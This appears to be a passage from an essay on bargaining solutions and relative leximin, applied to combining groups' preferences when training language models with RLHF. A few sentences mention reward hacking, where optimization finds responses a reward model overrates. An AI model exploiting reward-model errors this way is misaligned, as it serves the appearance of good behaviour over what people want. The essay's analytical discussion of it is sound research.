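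Relative leximin treats the status quo as another option, which affects the scale only if it extends someone's range. It doesn't here, because Ada's status quo payoff of 4 is in the middle of her range and Ben's 0 is his worst. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each extra unit in Ada's status quo payoff raises her final payoff by half a unit.

One reason to protect Ada's advantage is that she can walk away. If her job were worth 6 to her, relative leximin would still select (5, 5), and she would refuse. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give (8, 2), which she could accept. A theory of what negotiators will sign therefore has to account for the status quo, but an arbitrator who can impose an outcome doesn't need Ada's consent. Sprumont notes that Nash's solution was meant to predict the result of bargaining, whereas later writers often treat bargaining solutions as rules for a fair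 arbitrator.

*A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* presents it as a fairness axiom that a person's payoff should rise with the value of their fallback. This is plausible if Ada earned her fallback of 4, but much less plausible if she took it from Ben. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her 7 in both cases, because it depends only on the utilities. Relative leximin makes the opposite mistake by giving her 5 even when she has a right to her fallback.

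We can use the acceptable set to make this distinction. If Ada is entitled to at least 4, (0, 10) is not acceptable. Suppose Ben proposes a version of his business that compensates Ada and is worth (4, 6). Ada's range now runs from 4 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 6, so relative leximin also gives (7, 3). The dispute about the zero point then becomes one about whether anyone may push Ada below her fallback, which seems a better question.

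This approach is limited in practice because Sprumont's acceptable set can exclude options but not individual lotteries over them. If Ben can't offer compensation, excluding (0, 10) leaves only Ada's business and the status quo, so Ben gets nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this because it can exclude lotteries that leave Ada below 4 while keeping others that sometimes select Ben's business.

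### Sharing in an expansion

Restricted monotonicity resembles Sprumont's Independence of Inessential Expansions, since both apply when new options change nobody's best or worst. But restricted monotonicity is a bargaining axiom about the outcome people end up with. Sprumont's axiom concerns how the old lotteries are ranked, and it doesn't require anyone to benefit from the new options.

Relative utilitarianism can violate restricted monotonicity without violating Independence of Inessential Expansions. Among options worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), it chooses the third, which has the highest total. If (1, 0.7) is added, it chooses that instead, and Ben's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7, which violates restricted monotonicity. The ranking of the old lotteries hasn't changed, so Independence of Inessential Expansions isn't violated.

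According to Sprumont, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is egalitarian because it requires that everyone share in an expansion. In the theorem about relative leximin, the egalitarianism comes from Preference for Compromise instead. An egalitarian who dislikes poor compromises might therefore find the bargaining axioms more attractive, since they don't require anyone to accept (0.01, 0.01) in place of a tie between (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the bargaining axioms only select one outcome, so they don't help a committee that must choose between two inferior proposals because the best one has fallen through.

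Nehring (2000), in *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance*, finds a parallel in decisions by a single person who has no idea which state of the world is real. Nehring's rule treats the possible states like people bargaining with each other. It rescales utility in each state to run from 0 to 1 and selects a randomized choice that makes the rescaled utilities equal across states. One of Nehring's axioms is the direct counterpart, for choices, of Independence of Inessential Expansions.

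Suppose you have to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it scores 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and leaving it scores the reverse. The rule therefore recommends a fair coin toss, however much worse it is to get soaked than to carry an umbrella for nothing. This is the ambulance problem again, with states in place of people. The result may be easier to accept here, because Nehring assumes that the person can rank the consequences but has no measure of how far apart they are.

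### Why three people need leximin

With three people, the straight line towards the ideal point can end at an outcome even though another is better for one person and no worse for the others. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, give an example in which everyone has a fallback of 0. Three options each give one person 1 and the others 0. The remaining two give (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), where the line ends, and (0.6, 0.6, 0.7).

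The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), and the line towards it stops at (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), because no lottery gives both person 1 and person 2 more than 0.6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore leaves person 3 at 0.6, even though raising that person to 0.7 would make nobody worse off. Leximin selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.7).

With two people, a lottery could raise the worse-off person's utility by lowering the other's. Here, shifting probability towards person 1's favourite option would lower person 2's utility as well as person 3's, so giving up person 3's extra 0.1 can't raise the lowest utility.

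However, relative leximin can violate restricted monotonicity when there are three people. Suppose another option becomes available, worth (0.7, 0.7, 0.6). The best lottery is now a coin toss between this option and (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), which gives everyone 0.65. Person 3 loses 0.05, although the new option changed nobody's highest or lowest utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies restricted monotonicity in this case because it raises everyone from 0.6 to 0.65, but person 3 gains only because the original solution left them 0.1 below what they could have had without anyone else losing.

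Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) keeps efficiency and weakens monotonicity. In Driesen's statement of the weaker axiom, an expansion must not harm a person if it leaves unchanged the combinations of utilities available to everyone else. The axiom doesn't protect person 3 in the example, because the expansion lets persons 1 and 2 both have 0.7, which they couldn't before.

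Imai proved that only one solution satisfies this axiom, efficiency, symmetry, invariance to the zero and unit of utility, and a version of Nash's fourth axiom that applies only when the ideal point stays the same. That solution applies leximin to people's gains over the status quo, each divided by the person's greatest possible gain. If the status quo is the worst outcome for everyone, the solution selects the lottery that relative leximin ranks first.

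Goel and Krishnaswamy show how a group could reach the leximin outcome without an arbitrator who knows what its members want. They design a game in which outcomes compete in pairs, as in a tournament, and the leximin outcome wins if everyone acts strategically. However, the players must know one another's preferences, and each person's favourite outcome must leave everyone else with no gain over the status quo. The second condition is natural when people are dividing goods but not when they are choosing a policy.

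### What a set of utilities hides

Bargaining theory usually describes a problem by its status quo and the set of utilities people can reach. *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (Roemer, 1986) criticized this practice. As Sprumont explains the criticism, very different combinations of resources and preferences can produce the same set of utilities. Restricted monotonicity sounds reasonable when the set expands because there is more to share. But it also applies when only the preferences have changed, and then it makes no sense to require that everyone's utility be at least as high as before.

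In the earlier example of 100 coins, Ada is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of her share, and Ben is risk-neutral. Suppose instead that Ada is risk-neutral and Ben is cautious, with a utility of 1 minus the square of Ada's share. If they divide all the coins, Ben's utility is 1 minus the square of Ada's utility in both cases, so the sets of feasible utilities are identical.

| | Ada cautious | Ben cautious |
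|---|---|---|
| Utilities from 50 coins each | (0.71, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.75) |
| Utilities under Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.62, 0.62) |
| Coins under Kalai–Smorodinsky | (38, 62) | (62, 38) |

A solution that depends only on the set of utilities must give the same utilities in both cases, so it can't recommend 50 coins each in both. Chen and Maskin (1999) observe in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* that the usual approach therefore rules out what may be the most common way to divide a single good. An even split would also violate restricted monotonicity, because Ada's utility from her 50 coins falls from 0.71 to 0.5 when the tastes change.

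*Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (De Clippel, 2009) presents five very different problems that have the same set of utilities. In one, two risk-neutral people share up to $4, and $2 each is the natural agreement. In another, two people with different tastes divide four apples and four bananas, and no agreement is as obvious. Standard bargaining theory must treat these problems alike, even before any of its axioms apply.

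De Clippel's remedy starts from the goods and the two people's preferences over lotteries. The monotonicity axiom then applies only when new outcomes become available and preferences stay the same. Another axiom makes preferences over unavailable outcomes irrelevant. If there are at least two kinds of goods, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies these axioms and some standard conditions.

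With only one good, other solutions remain possible. For example, one could start from a fair coin toss between the two people's favourite outcomes and divide any further gains in utility in proportion to the largest amount of the good each person could receive. If Ada could get up to three units and Ben only one, she would get three quarters of the further gains. With several goods, applying this method would require comparing bundles that may not be available, so the result would depend on preferences over unavailable outcomes.

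Sprumont also starts from options and preferences, but the options needn't be divisions of goods, there can be any number of people, and the result is a full ranking. Independence of Inessential Expansions explicitly keeps preferences over the old lotteries fixed, so new resources can't be confused with new tastes. Sprumont derives from the axioms that only people's scores matter, rather than building this into the description of a problem.

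This answers Roemer's complaint about what the axioms mean, but not the larger complaint about justice. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, agrees with Roemer that principles of justice must depend on which goods people receive, not just on how well the goods satisfy their preferences. Relative egalitarianism can't meet this requirement, because neutrality prevents it from treating medicine differently from opera tickets.

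Scanlon gives the example of people whose religions impose heavy burdens or feelings of guilt. Equalizing welfare might require compensating them for their beliefs. Scanlon finds this odd, because believers see their religion as true, not as bad luck. A just society should instead give everyone a fair opportunity to practise a religion. Relative leximin cannot separate that opportunity from the satisfaction people get from it.

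### When there is more to share

Restricted monotonicity doesn't apply to an expansion that improves someone's best outcome, as growth usually does. In *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) study the division of a "cake", such as land or broadcasting time, whose parts people value differently. Relative leximin still guarantees each of *n* people at least 1/*n* of the value they place on the whole cake. They prove that if someone leaves, nobody who remains is worse off, but some people can lose if the cake grows.

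In their example, Alice and Bob want only two slices, which they value at 9 each. Carl, David and Eve value these slices at 4 each, and each of the three also values at 10 one slice that nobody else wants. Alice and Bob get the two contested slices, and the others get the slices that only they want.

A new slice then becomes available, worth 18 to each of Carl, David and Eve but nothing to Alice and Bob. If the three share it equally, each has 16 out of a possible 36, or 0.44. Alice and Bob still have 0.5, so relative leximin transfers some of their land to the other three.

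| | Value before | Score before | Value after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob, each | 9 | 0.50 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Carl, David and Eve, each | 10 | 0.56 | 16.3 | 0.45 |

Alice and Bob would have been better off if nobody had found the new slice, so they have a reason to hide or destroy it. The result is hard to defend as a fair sharing of concessions. Carl, David and Eve all prefer what they have now to what they had before, but their scores have fallen because their best possible outcomes have improved even more, and Alice and Bob have to give up land as a result.

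One solution is to stop rescaling when the cake changes. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that leximin over unrescaled values never harms anyone when the cake grows. But this rule requires values that are comparable between people, and it no longer guarantees everyone 1/*n* of the cake. Chen and Maskin study a related problem, in which better technology makes people's resources more productive. They suggest fixing the scale without direct comparisons of welfare, by setting each person's utility to 1 at the best outcome they could have under any possible technology.

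The Nash product does better here than either version of leximin. It keeps the 1/*n* guarantee, and Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that it harms nobody when the cake grows or someone leaves, and that under it nobody prefers another person's piece. Relative leximin can cause such envy. In another of their examples, it gives Alice a piece she values at two fifths of the cake and Bob a piece she values at three fifths.

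The product succeeds here even though it failed in the example where (1, 0.7) became available. That option changed nobody's best outcome, whereas adding a slice that someone values always improves that person's best outcome. The proof also assumes that a piece is worth the sum of what its parts are worth, so it doesn't cover goods that are worth more together, such as a left shoe and a right shoe.

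## Using the rule to combine preferences in AI systems

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements about which responses are better. When groups judge differently, developers have to decide how to balance their preferences. The numbers that represent each group's preferences lack a common scale, just as Ada's and Ben's utilities did. Relative leximin could supply one, but a language model can behave in far more ways than anyone can list, and nobody knows its users' preferences exactly.

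### What learned rewards measure

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a number, and then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the standard formula for fitting rewards, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that someone prefers the first is

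exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Adding the same number to both rewards multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probability doesn't change. The comparisons therefore determine the differences between rewards but not their zero point.

The unit measures how consistently people choose. A difference of 1 means people choose the higher-rated response 73% of the time, and a difference of 8 means they do so 99.97% of the time. A small difference might mean that a group hardly cares, that its members answer carelessly, or that they disagree. If 73% of a group strongly prefer one response and the other 27% just as strongly prefer the alternative, the fitted difference is still 1.

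Suppose two groups have separate reward models, and developers can choose between two policies (ways of responding to prompts). The first policy gives group 1 an expected reward of 8 and group 2 an expected reward of 0, while the second gives them 0 and 1. Developers can also mix the policies by picking one at random for each conversation. If they pick the first with probability *p*, the groups' expected rewards are 8*p* and 1 − *p*. Maximin makes these equal by setting *p* to 1/9, so both groups get an expected reward of 8/9, which is 11% of group 1's range but 89% of group 2's.

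| Rule | Probability of the first policy | Group 1's score | Group 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw rewards | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Maximin on raw rewards | 11% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Maximin after adding 10 to group 2's rewards | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Relative leximin | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third row uses the same comparisons as the second. Adding 10 to all of group 2's rewards does not change which responses the reward model predicts its members will prefer, but it makes group 1 the worse-off group under every mixture. Range normalization removes both the arbitrary constant and the effect of consistency on the unit, so each group gets half of its range.

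### Maximin on raw rewards

Chakraborty and colleagues' method takes the minimum over groups' learned rewards without putting them on a common scale. It first sorts people into a fixed number of groups by assigning each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refitting the reward models to their new members, and repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the model to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

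In Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators with conflicting tastes, and the language model was Tulu2-7B, which is small and old by current standards. When one group had ten annotators for every one in the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42% of the time. They then compared trained models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, again using GPT-4, this time as the judge. Across three pairs of groups, training on the lopsided data gave the minority a win rate of 45–46%, leaving it worse off than without this training. The maximin method raised this to 56–60%, and the majority also did slightly better.

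This is good evidence for using separate reward models when a minority has different tastes. It is much weaker evidence that raw rewards are comparable, because the same model simulated both groups and may have answered with about the same consistency for each. Real groups could differ much more in how consistently they answer.

A later framework, *Projection Optimization* (2025), includes this maximin objective as a limiting case and also applies it to unnormalized expected rewards. *MPO* (2025) points out that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training and using several reward models takes a lot of compute.

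### The procedure for policies

To apply relative leximin instead, developers could follow four steps:

1. Decide which policies are admissible, and which prompts to judge them on.
2. For each group, find the highest and lowest expected reward that any admissible policy achieves.
3. Rescale the group's rewards so that these become 1 and 0.
4. Apply leximin to the rescaled rewards.

Developers can complete the last step with a few linear programmes if they have a short list of policies. Otherwise, they could use the method of Hartman and colleagues, which requires only a way to maximize weighted sums of utilities. Training a language model on a weighted sum of rewards attempts this, but nobody can guarantee how close it gets to the maximum. Developers would also need to adjust the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because it is in the same units as the raw rewards.

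The options here are whole policies, not individual responses, and treating them that way can leave every group better off. Suppose half of all prompts are about medicine and half are about poetry, and two groups want opposite things on both. Medicine accounts for 90% of group 1's range and poetry for 10%, while the reverse is true for group 2. If developers rescale rewards separately for each prompt, the two groups appear to have equal stakes in every prompt, and a coin toss on each gives both groups 0.5. If they rescale once for the whole policy, the best policy gives group 1 what it wants on medicine and group 2 what it wants on poetry, and both groups score 0.9.

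The rule suits an AI system that makes millions of decisions under one policy better than a committee making a single choice, because the groups can trade concessions across topics and their scales stay fixed from one prompt to the next.

### The closest experiments

Nobody appears to have tested the full relative leximin rule on an AI system that serves groups with different preferences, but two studies come close in different ways.

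*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) is about several people who want different things from a system that acts over time. A system can infer what someone values from their behaviour, but multiplying that person's reward function by a positive number or adding a constant wouldn't change the behaviour. The paper describes the same rescaling that relative egalitarianism uses.

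To choose a policy, they prefer a rule that doesn't use these scores. It measures how good a policy is for each person by the share of the policy space, by volume, that the person considers no better, much like the share-of-lotteries measure in Sprumont's counterexample. It then maximizes the lowest share. They prove that there is always a policy that gives everyone a share of at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, however many people there are.

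The share of policies that a person finds no better than the chosen one can be very different from that person's range-normalized score. Suppose ten people each want a different one of ten actions, and the system picks an action at random, with equal probabilities. Everyone scores 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, but each person finds this policy at least as good as about 61% of all policies, because most policies also give that person's favourite action a low probability.

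The experiments simulated an inspector who can check only one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cared about particular warehouses, and the experimenters multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. The table gives the Gini index of the results on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1.

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random warehouses |
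|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Leximin on returns | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count using volumes | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Highest minimum share | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Alamdari and colleagues report that leximin was sensitive to the scale of people's rewards, so they evidently applied it to the raw returns. With ten people, it produced no more equality than adding up the returns. This counts against leximin on raw returns but not against relative leximin, which would have ignored the random scaling factors. By definition, no rule can give the worst-off person a higher range-normalized score than relative leximin does. Relative leximin would also have been easy to include, because linear programmes can find everyone's best and worst policies in an environment this small.

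The other study rescales first and then maximizes the minimum, but for predictions instead of preferences. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, consider a single predictor that has to serve several groups. They start from a baseline that ignores all information about individuals, such as predicting the average income for everyone. A group's score is the reduction in its prediction error from the baseline, divided by the largest reduction that any available predictor could achieve for that group:

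(baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

Maximizing the lowest score gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with the baseline as the status quo.

The paper's main example uses age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Age can reduce prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. An existing method, minimax regret, minimizes the largest absolute gap between a group's error and its lowest possible error. It achieved 82% of the possible reduction for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions became worse than the baseline. If the possible reductions are 10 units for non-white workers and 1 for white workers, the groups are about 1.8 and 1.7 units short of their best, so the absolute gaps are almost equal. Maximizing the lowest relative improvement instead achieved 57%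 of the possible reduction for both groups.

Equalizing the absolute reductions instead would have the opposite problem, giving white workers nearly all of their possible improvement and non-white workers very little of theirs.

Groups often differ in how much a system can do for them. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of a state, a feature and a pair of groups in US census data. The two groups' possible improvements were within 25% of each other in only 27% of cases, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. This supports rescaling when such differences exist, but it doesn't show that going from the bottom to the top of one's range is worth the same to everyone.

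The experiments had only two groups each. For more than two groups, Han and colleagues define a leximin version but leave computing it efficiently to future work.

### Finding the best and worst policies

Han and colleagues' choice of zero avoids a serious problem with the procedure for policies. A language model's worst possible policy might be to answer every prompt with gibberish. Like option D in the earlier example, this policy can change the result even though nobody would choose it.

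Suppose gibberish has a reward of −2 for group 1 and −9 for group 2 in the earlier example. Both groups now have a range of 10. After normalization, the first policy scores 1 for group 1 and 0.9 for group 2, while the second scores 0.2 and 1. Relative leximin therefore gives the first policy a probability of 89% instead of 50%. Group 2 loses influence because it rates gibberish so low that the two real policies get almost the same normalized score from it.

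Ignoring dominated options, as Gonczarowski and Segev do, would remove gibberish but not necessarily a policy that insults group 2 and flatters group 1. Developers could admit only policies within some distance of the starting model, which would exclude constant gibberish. The ranges would then depend on the distance they chose.

Another option is to measure utilities from a baseline. For a language model, the obvious baseline is the model before preference training. Using it would turn the rule into a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers have to specify each party's fallback in such methods and usually leave it implicit. If the starting model already suits one group, that group keeps part of its advantage, as Ada did because of her job. This seems hard to defend if the model suits the group only because its members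 wrote most of the text on the internet.

Even with a clear set of policies, the endpoints are difficult to measure. The reward model was trained on comparisons between fairly normal responses, so its ratings of very strange ones are unreliable. Searching for the policy with the highest reward tends to find responses that the model overrates, a problem called reward hacking, while searching for the lowest finds responses that it underrates.

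Suppose a search finds a new policy that is worth 0 to group 2, and group 1's reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 16. If developers don't notice the mistake, this policy counts as group 1's favourite, and relative leximin uses it half the time. If they discard the policy but forget to lower the upper endpoint of group 1's range, the first policy's score for group 1 falls from 1 to 0.5. The rule compensates by using the first policy two thirds of the time, so group 1 gains from an error in its own reward model.

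Errors in measuring a group's risk have a larger effect on its score when its range is small. Han and colleagues prove a bound on how far the lowest score falls below its best possible value when the predictor is learned from a sample. The bound is proportional to the error in measuring each group's risk, divided by the smallest range. The measurement error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if the smallest range is ten times smaller, the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as much data.

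### Rescaling objectives during training

Several recent training methods rescale rewards before combining them, but they do this for objectives such as accuracy and brevity, not for groups of people. They also add the rescaled rewards together, so they are closer to relative utilitarianism, with standard deviations in place of ranges.

Most of these methods modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several objectives, developers often add up the rewards before rescaling the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) showed that this favours whichever objective varies most, which encourages reward hacking. Reweighting each objective according to its variance avoided this in tests on simple simulated choices, translation and instruction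 following.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that rescaling the total reward also hides differences between responses. Suppose a model writes two responses, and two objectives each give a reward of 0 or 1. If one response fails both objectives and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO rescales both pairs to −0.71 and 0.71, so meeting the second objective earns nothing extra. Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards for each objective separately and then add the results, which gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. Their method improved accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and it kept more responses short.

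Liu and colleagues found that putting objectives on the same scale didn't make the model optimize them equally. If one was much easier, the model often optimized mainly that one, even when they gave it a lower weight. Rewarding the easier objective only after the harder one reached a threshold worked better. Leximin would also prioritize whichever score is lowest, but they didn't test it.

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) objects that rescaling each objective by its own standard deviation changes its effective weight and can alter which responses rank higher. For example, if all the responses succeed and differ slightly in efficiency, rescaling magnifies that difference. Its alternative keeps the original combined reward and sets a minimum for the divisor.

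The same objection applies to range normalization, because it stretches even a group's very faint preferences to fill the whole scale. But setting a minimum range wouldn't be a simple fix for relative leximin. To decide that a range below 0.1 is too small for any group, developers would need a unit that means the same thing for every group, and the rule exists because there is no such unit.

The statistics also change as the model learns. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) therefore measures each reward's mean and standard deviation on the starting model and keeps them fixed during training. Relative leximin similarly needs fixed endpoints. If developers kept recalculating them from the model's current behavior, a group's score could fall merely because training had produced a better outcome for that group.

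### Normalization in a heart-transplant study

The choice of scale can affect life-and-death decisions, such as how to allocate donor hearts. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities how an allocation system should balance six objectives, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and fairness to disadvantaged patients. Respondents answered about 40 questions each on average, comparing the overall results of two hypothetical policies at a time instead of deciding between individual patients.

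The study rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 and represents each person's priorities by six weights. The total size of the weights is arbitrary, since doubling them all leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that combining people's priorities "requires fixing a common normalization". They describe two options, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1, and then average across people. Either way, the result is a utilitarian rule that doesn't use each person's best and worst feasible policies, so it differs from both relative utilitarianism and relative egalitarianism.

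An example with two objectives shows why this matters. Person 1 cares only about the first objective, and person 2 weights both equally. The two feasible policies, X and Y, achieve (0.6, 0) and (0.4, 1) on the objectives.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, weights adding up to 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Y, weights adding up to 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| X, range-normalized | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
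| Y, range-normalized | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With weights that add up to 1, Y wins because person 2 has twice as much at stake. Person 2 has more at stake because feasible policies differ much more on the second objective, which person 1 doesn't care about. After range normalization the two policies are tied, and relative leximin recommends a coin toss. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, person 2's weights rise from 0.5 to about 0.71 each while person 1's stay the same, which gives more influence to people with mixed priorities.

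Zilberstein and colleagues have a good reason not to measure from the best and worst feasible policies. The feasible policies depend on the supply of donors, the patients and medical practice, and the researchers wanted weights that people could reuse when these change. One could instead fix a broad set of possible policies in advance, as in Peitler and Schlag's second theorem, but someone would have to choose that set.

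The respondents gave years of life gained the highest average weight, 0.37, and the distance hearts travel the lowest, 0.04. In a simulation based on real cases from 2019, a policy trained on the average weights achieved 95% of the value of the best allocation possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. It raised the average years of life gained per donor from 4.5 to 10.1, but also raised the average distance from 610 to 731 miles. The 95% figure measures how well the policy serves the average weights, not whether averaging was fair to people with unusual priorities.

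### How the groups are drawn

The heart-transplant study combined the preferences of individuals, but a language model may have millions of users, most of whom have made few or no comparisons. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF combine the preferences of groups instead. When relative leximin is applied to groups, a group's size does not affect its priority.

Suppose 90% of users prefer one policy and 10% prefer another. If developers treat all the users as one group, the group's reward model favours the majority's policy, and that policy is chosen. If they treat the two sides as separate groups, relative leximin recommends a coin toss. The minority's chance of getting its preferred policy rises from zero to one half because of how the developers grouped the users.

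Dividing a group whose members all agree has much less effect. If the 90% became nine groups with identical preferences, the best mixture would still be a coin toss, as in the restaurant example. Relative leximin is therefore hard to manipulate by creating duplicate groups but easy to manipulate by separating or hiding dissenters.

Using an algorithm to find the groups doesn't settle how many there should be. Chakraborty and colleagues set theirs to find two clusters, and after four rounds it had sorted every simulated user correctly, but the simulation contained exactly two groups. Real people may agree about politics and disagree about humour, so there may be no correct number of groups.

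### Misreporting

Under maximin on raw rewards, a group can gain by answering inconsistently. If group 1 in the first example chose its preferred response only 62% of the time, its reward difference would shrink from 8 to 0.5, and the first policy's probability would rise from 11% to 67%. After range normalization, the group would gain nothing by answering this way or by exaggerating the strength of every preference by the same factor.

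But people can still gain by lying about compromises. Suppose the policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If both groups are honest, relative leximin picks the third. If group 1 claims that this compromise is worth only 0.5 to it, the rule picks group 1's favourite policy with probability one sixth and the compromise otherwise. Group 1's true score rises to 0.75, and group 2's falls to 0.58. A bigger lie can leave group 1 worse off than honesty. If it claims that the compromise is worth only 0.2, the rule picks each of the other two policies with probability one half, and group 1 gets 0.5.

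*Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (Psomas and Verma, 2022) counts a lie as an obvious manipulation if it improves the best or worst result a person could get, across everything others might report. When a rule allocates indivisible goods to maximize the lowest utility, claiming to want only one item is an obvious manipulation. The rule avoids leaving anyone with zero utility where possible, so it gives the liar that item whenever it can do so. An honest person who values everything at least a little might end up with their least favourite item.

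Lotteries remove this problem when people are dividing goods. Under relative leximin, an honest person can expect at least 1/*n* of the value they place on all the goods. No lie can guarantee more, because the other people might all report the liar's true preferences. Each of them would then get at least 1/*n* of the total as the liar values it, leaving at most 1/*n* for the liar. In the best case, nobody else wants what the honest person wants, and that person gets all of it. Someone who knows what others will report can still gain by lying, as group 1 did in the example with the compromise.

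In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that existing RLHF methods can go badly wrong even if only one person misreports their preferences. A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, and they prove that any such method must perform *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of people. They propose a median-based method that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, provided the data cover enough cases.

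Alamdari and colleagues are more optimistic about systems that infer preferences from behaviour. To mislead such a system, people would have to act as if they had different preferences and predict how this would change the collective policy. This protection is weaker for language models that learn from explicit ratings, because giving a false rating takes almost no effort.

### What Sprumont's theorem covers

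Sprumont's theorem applies to AI systems as it does to anything else if there is a definite list of policies and we know exactly how each person ranks all the lotteries over them. Someone who accepts the five axioms must then use relative leximin. The theorem doesn't determine which policies belong on the list. Peitler and Schlag make a similar point about Sprumont's 2019 paper, where the set of relevant outcomes is given as part of the problem and the axioms don't determine what it should contain.

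Sprumont's theorem doesn't cover limits on how far a policy can move from the starting model. His acceptable set contains particular options and every lottery over them, whereas a distance limit can allow a mixture of two policies while forbidding each policy on its own. Relative leximin still gives an answer in that case, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

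Learned rewards fit the theorem even less well, because they come from how often people choose one response over another rather than from choices between lotteries. Suppose a group prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model puts B halfway between A and C, so B has a range-normalized reward of 0.5. But the group's members might all prefer B for certain to a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, in which case their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for B would be above 0.8. Range normalization can't fix this mismatch, because it changes only the zero and the unit of the reward scale and leaves B halfway between A and C.

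Errors of this kind can change which policy the rule selects, and because of leximin's tie-breaks, even a tiny error can cause somebody a large loss. Under Han and colleagues' bound, a predictor fitted to enough data comes close to the highest possible minimum score, but the bound doesn't cover anyone above the minimum.

When developers have only a few policies to choose from, they could avoid learned rewards by letting people try each one and then measuring their utilities with lotteries, as with Ada's film. With five policies, each person would name a best and a worst, then compare each of the other three with lotteries between those two. This would be slow for a large population, but a representative sample could do it, and the rule would then combine the utilities of individuals instead of those of groups that an algorithm had formed.
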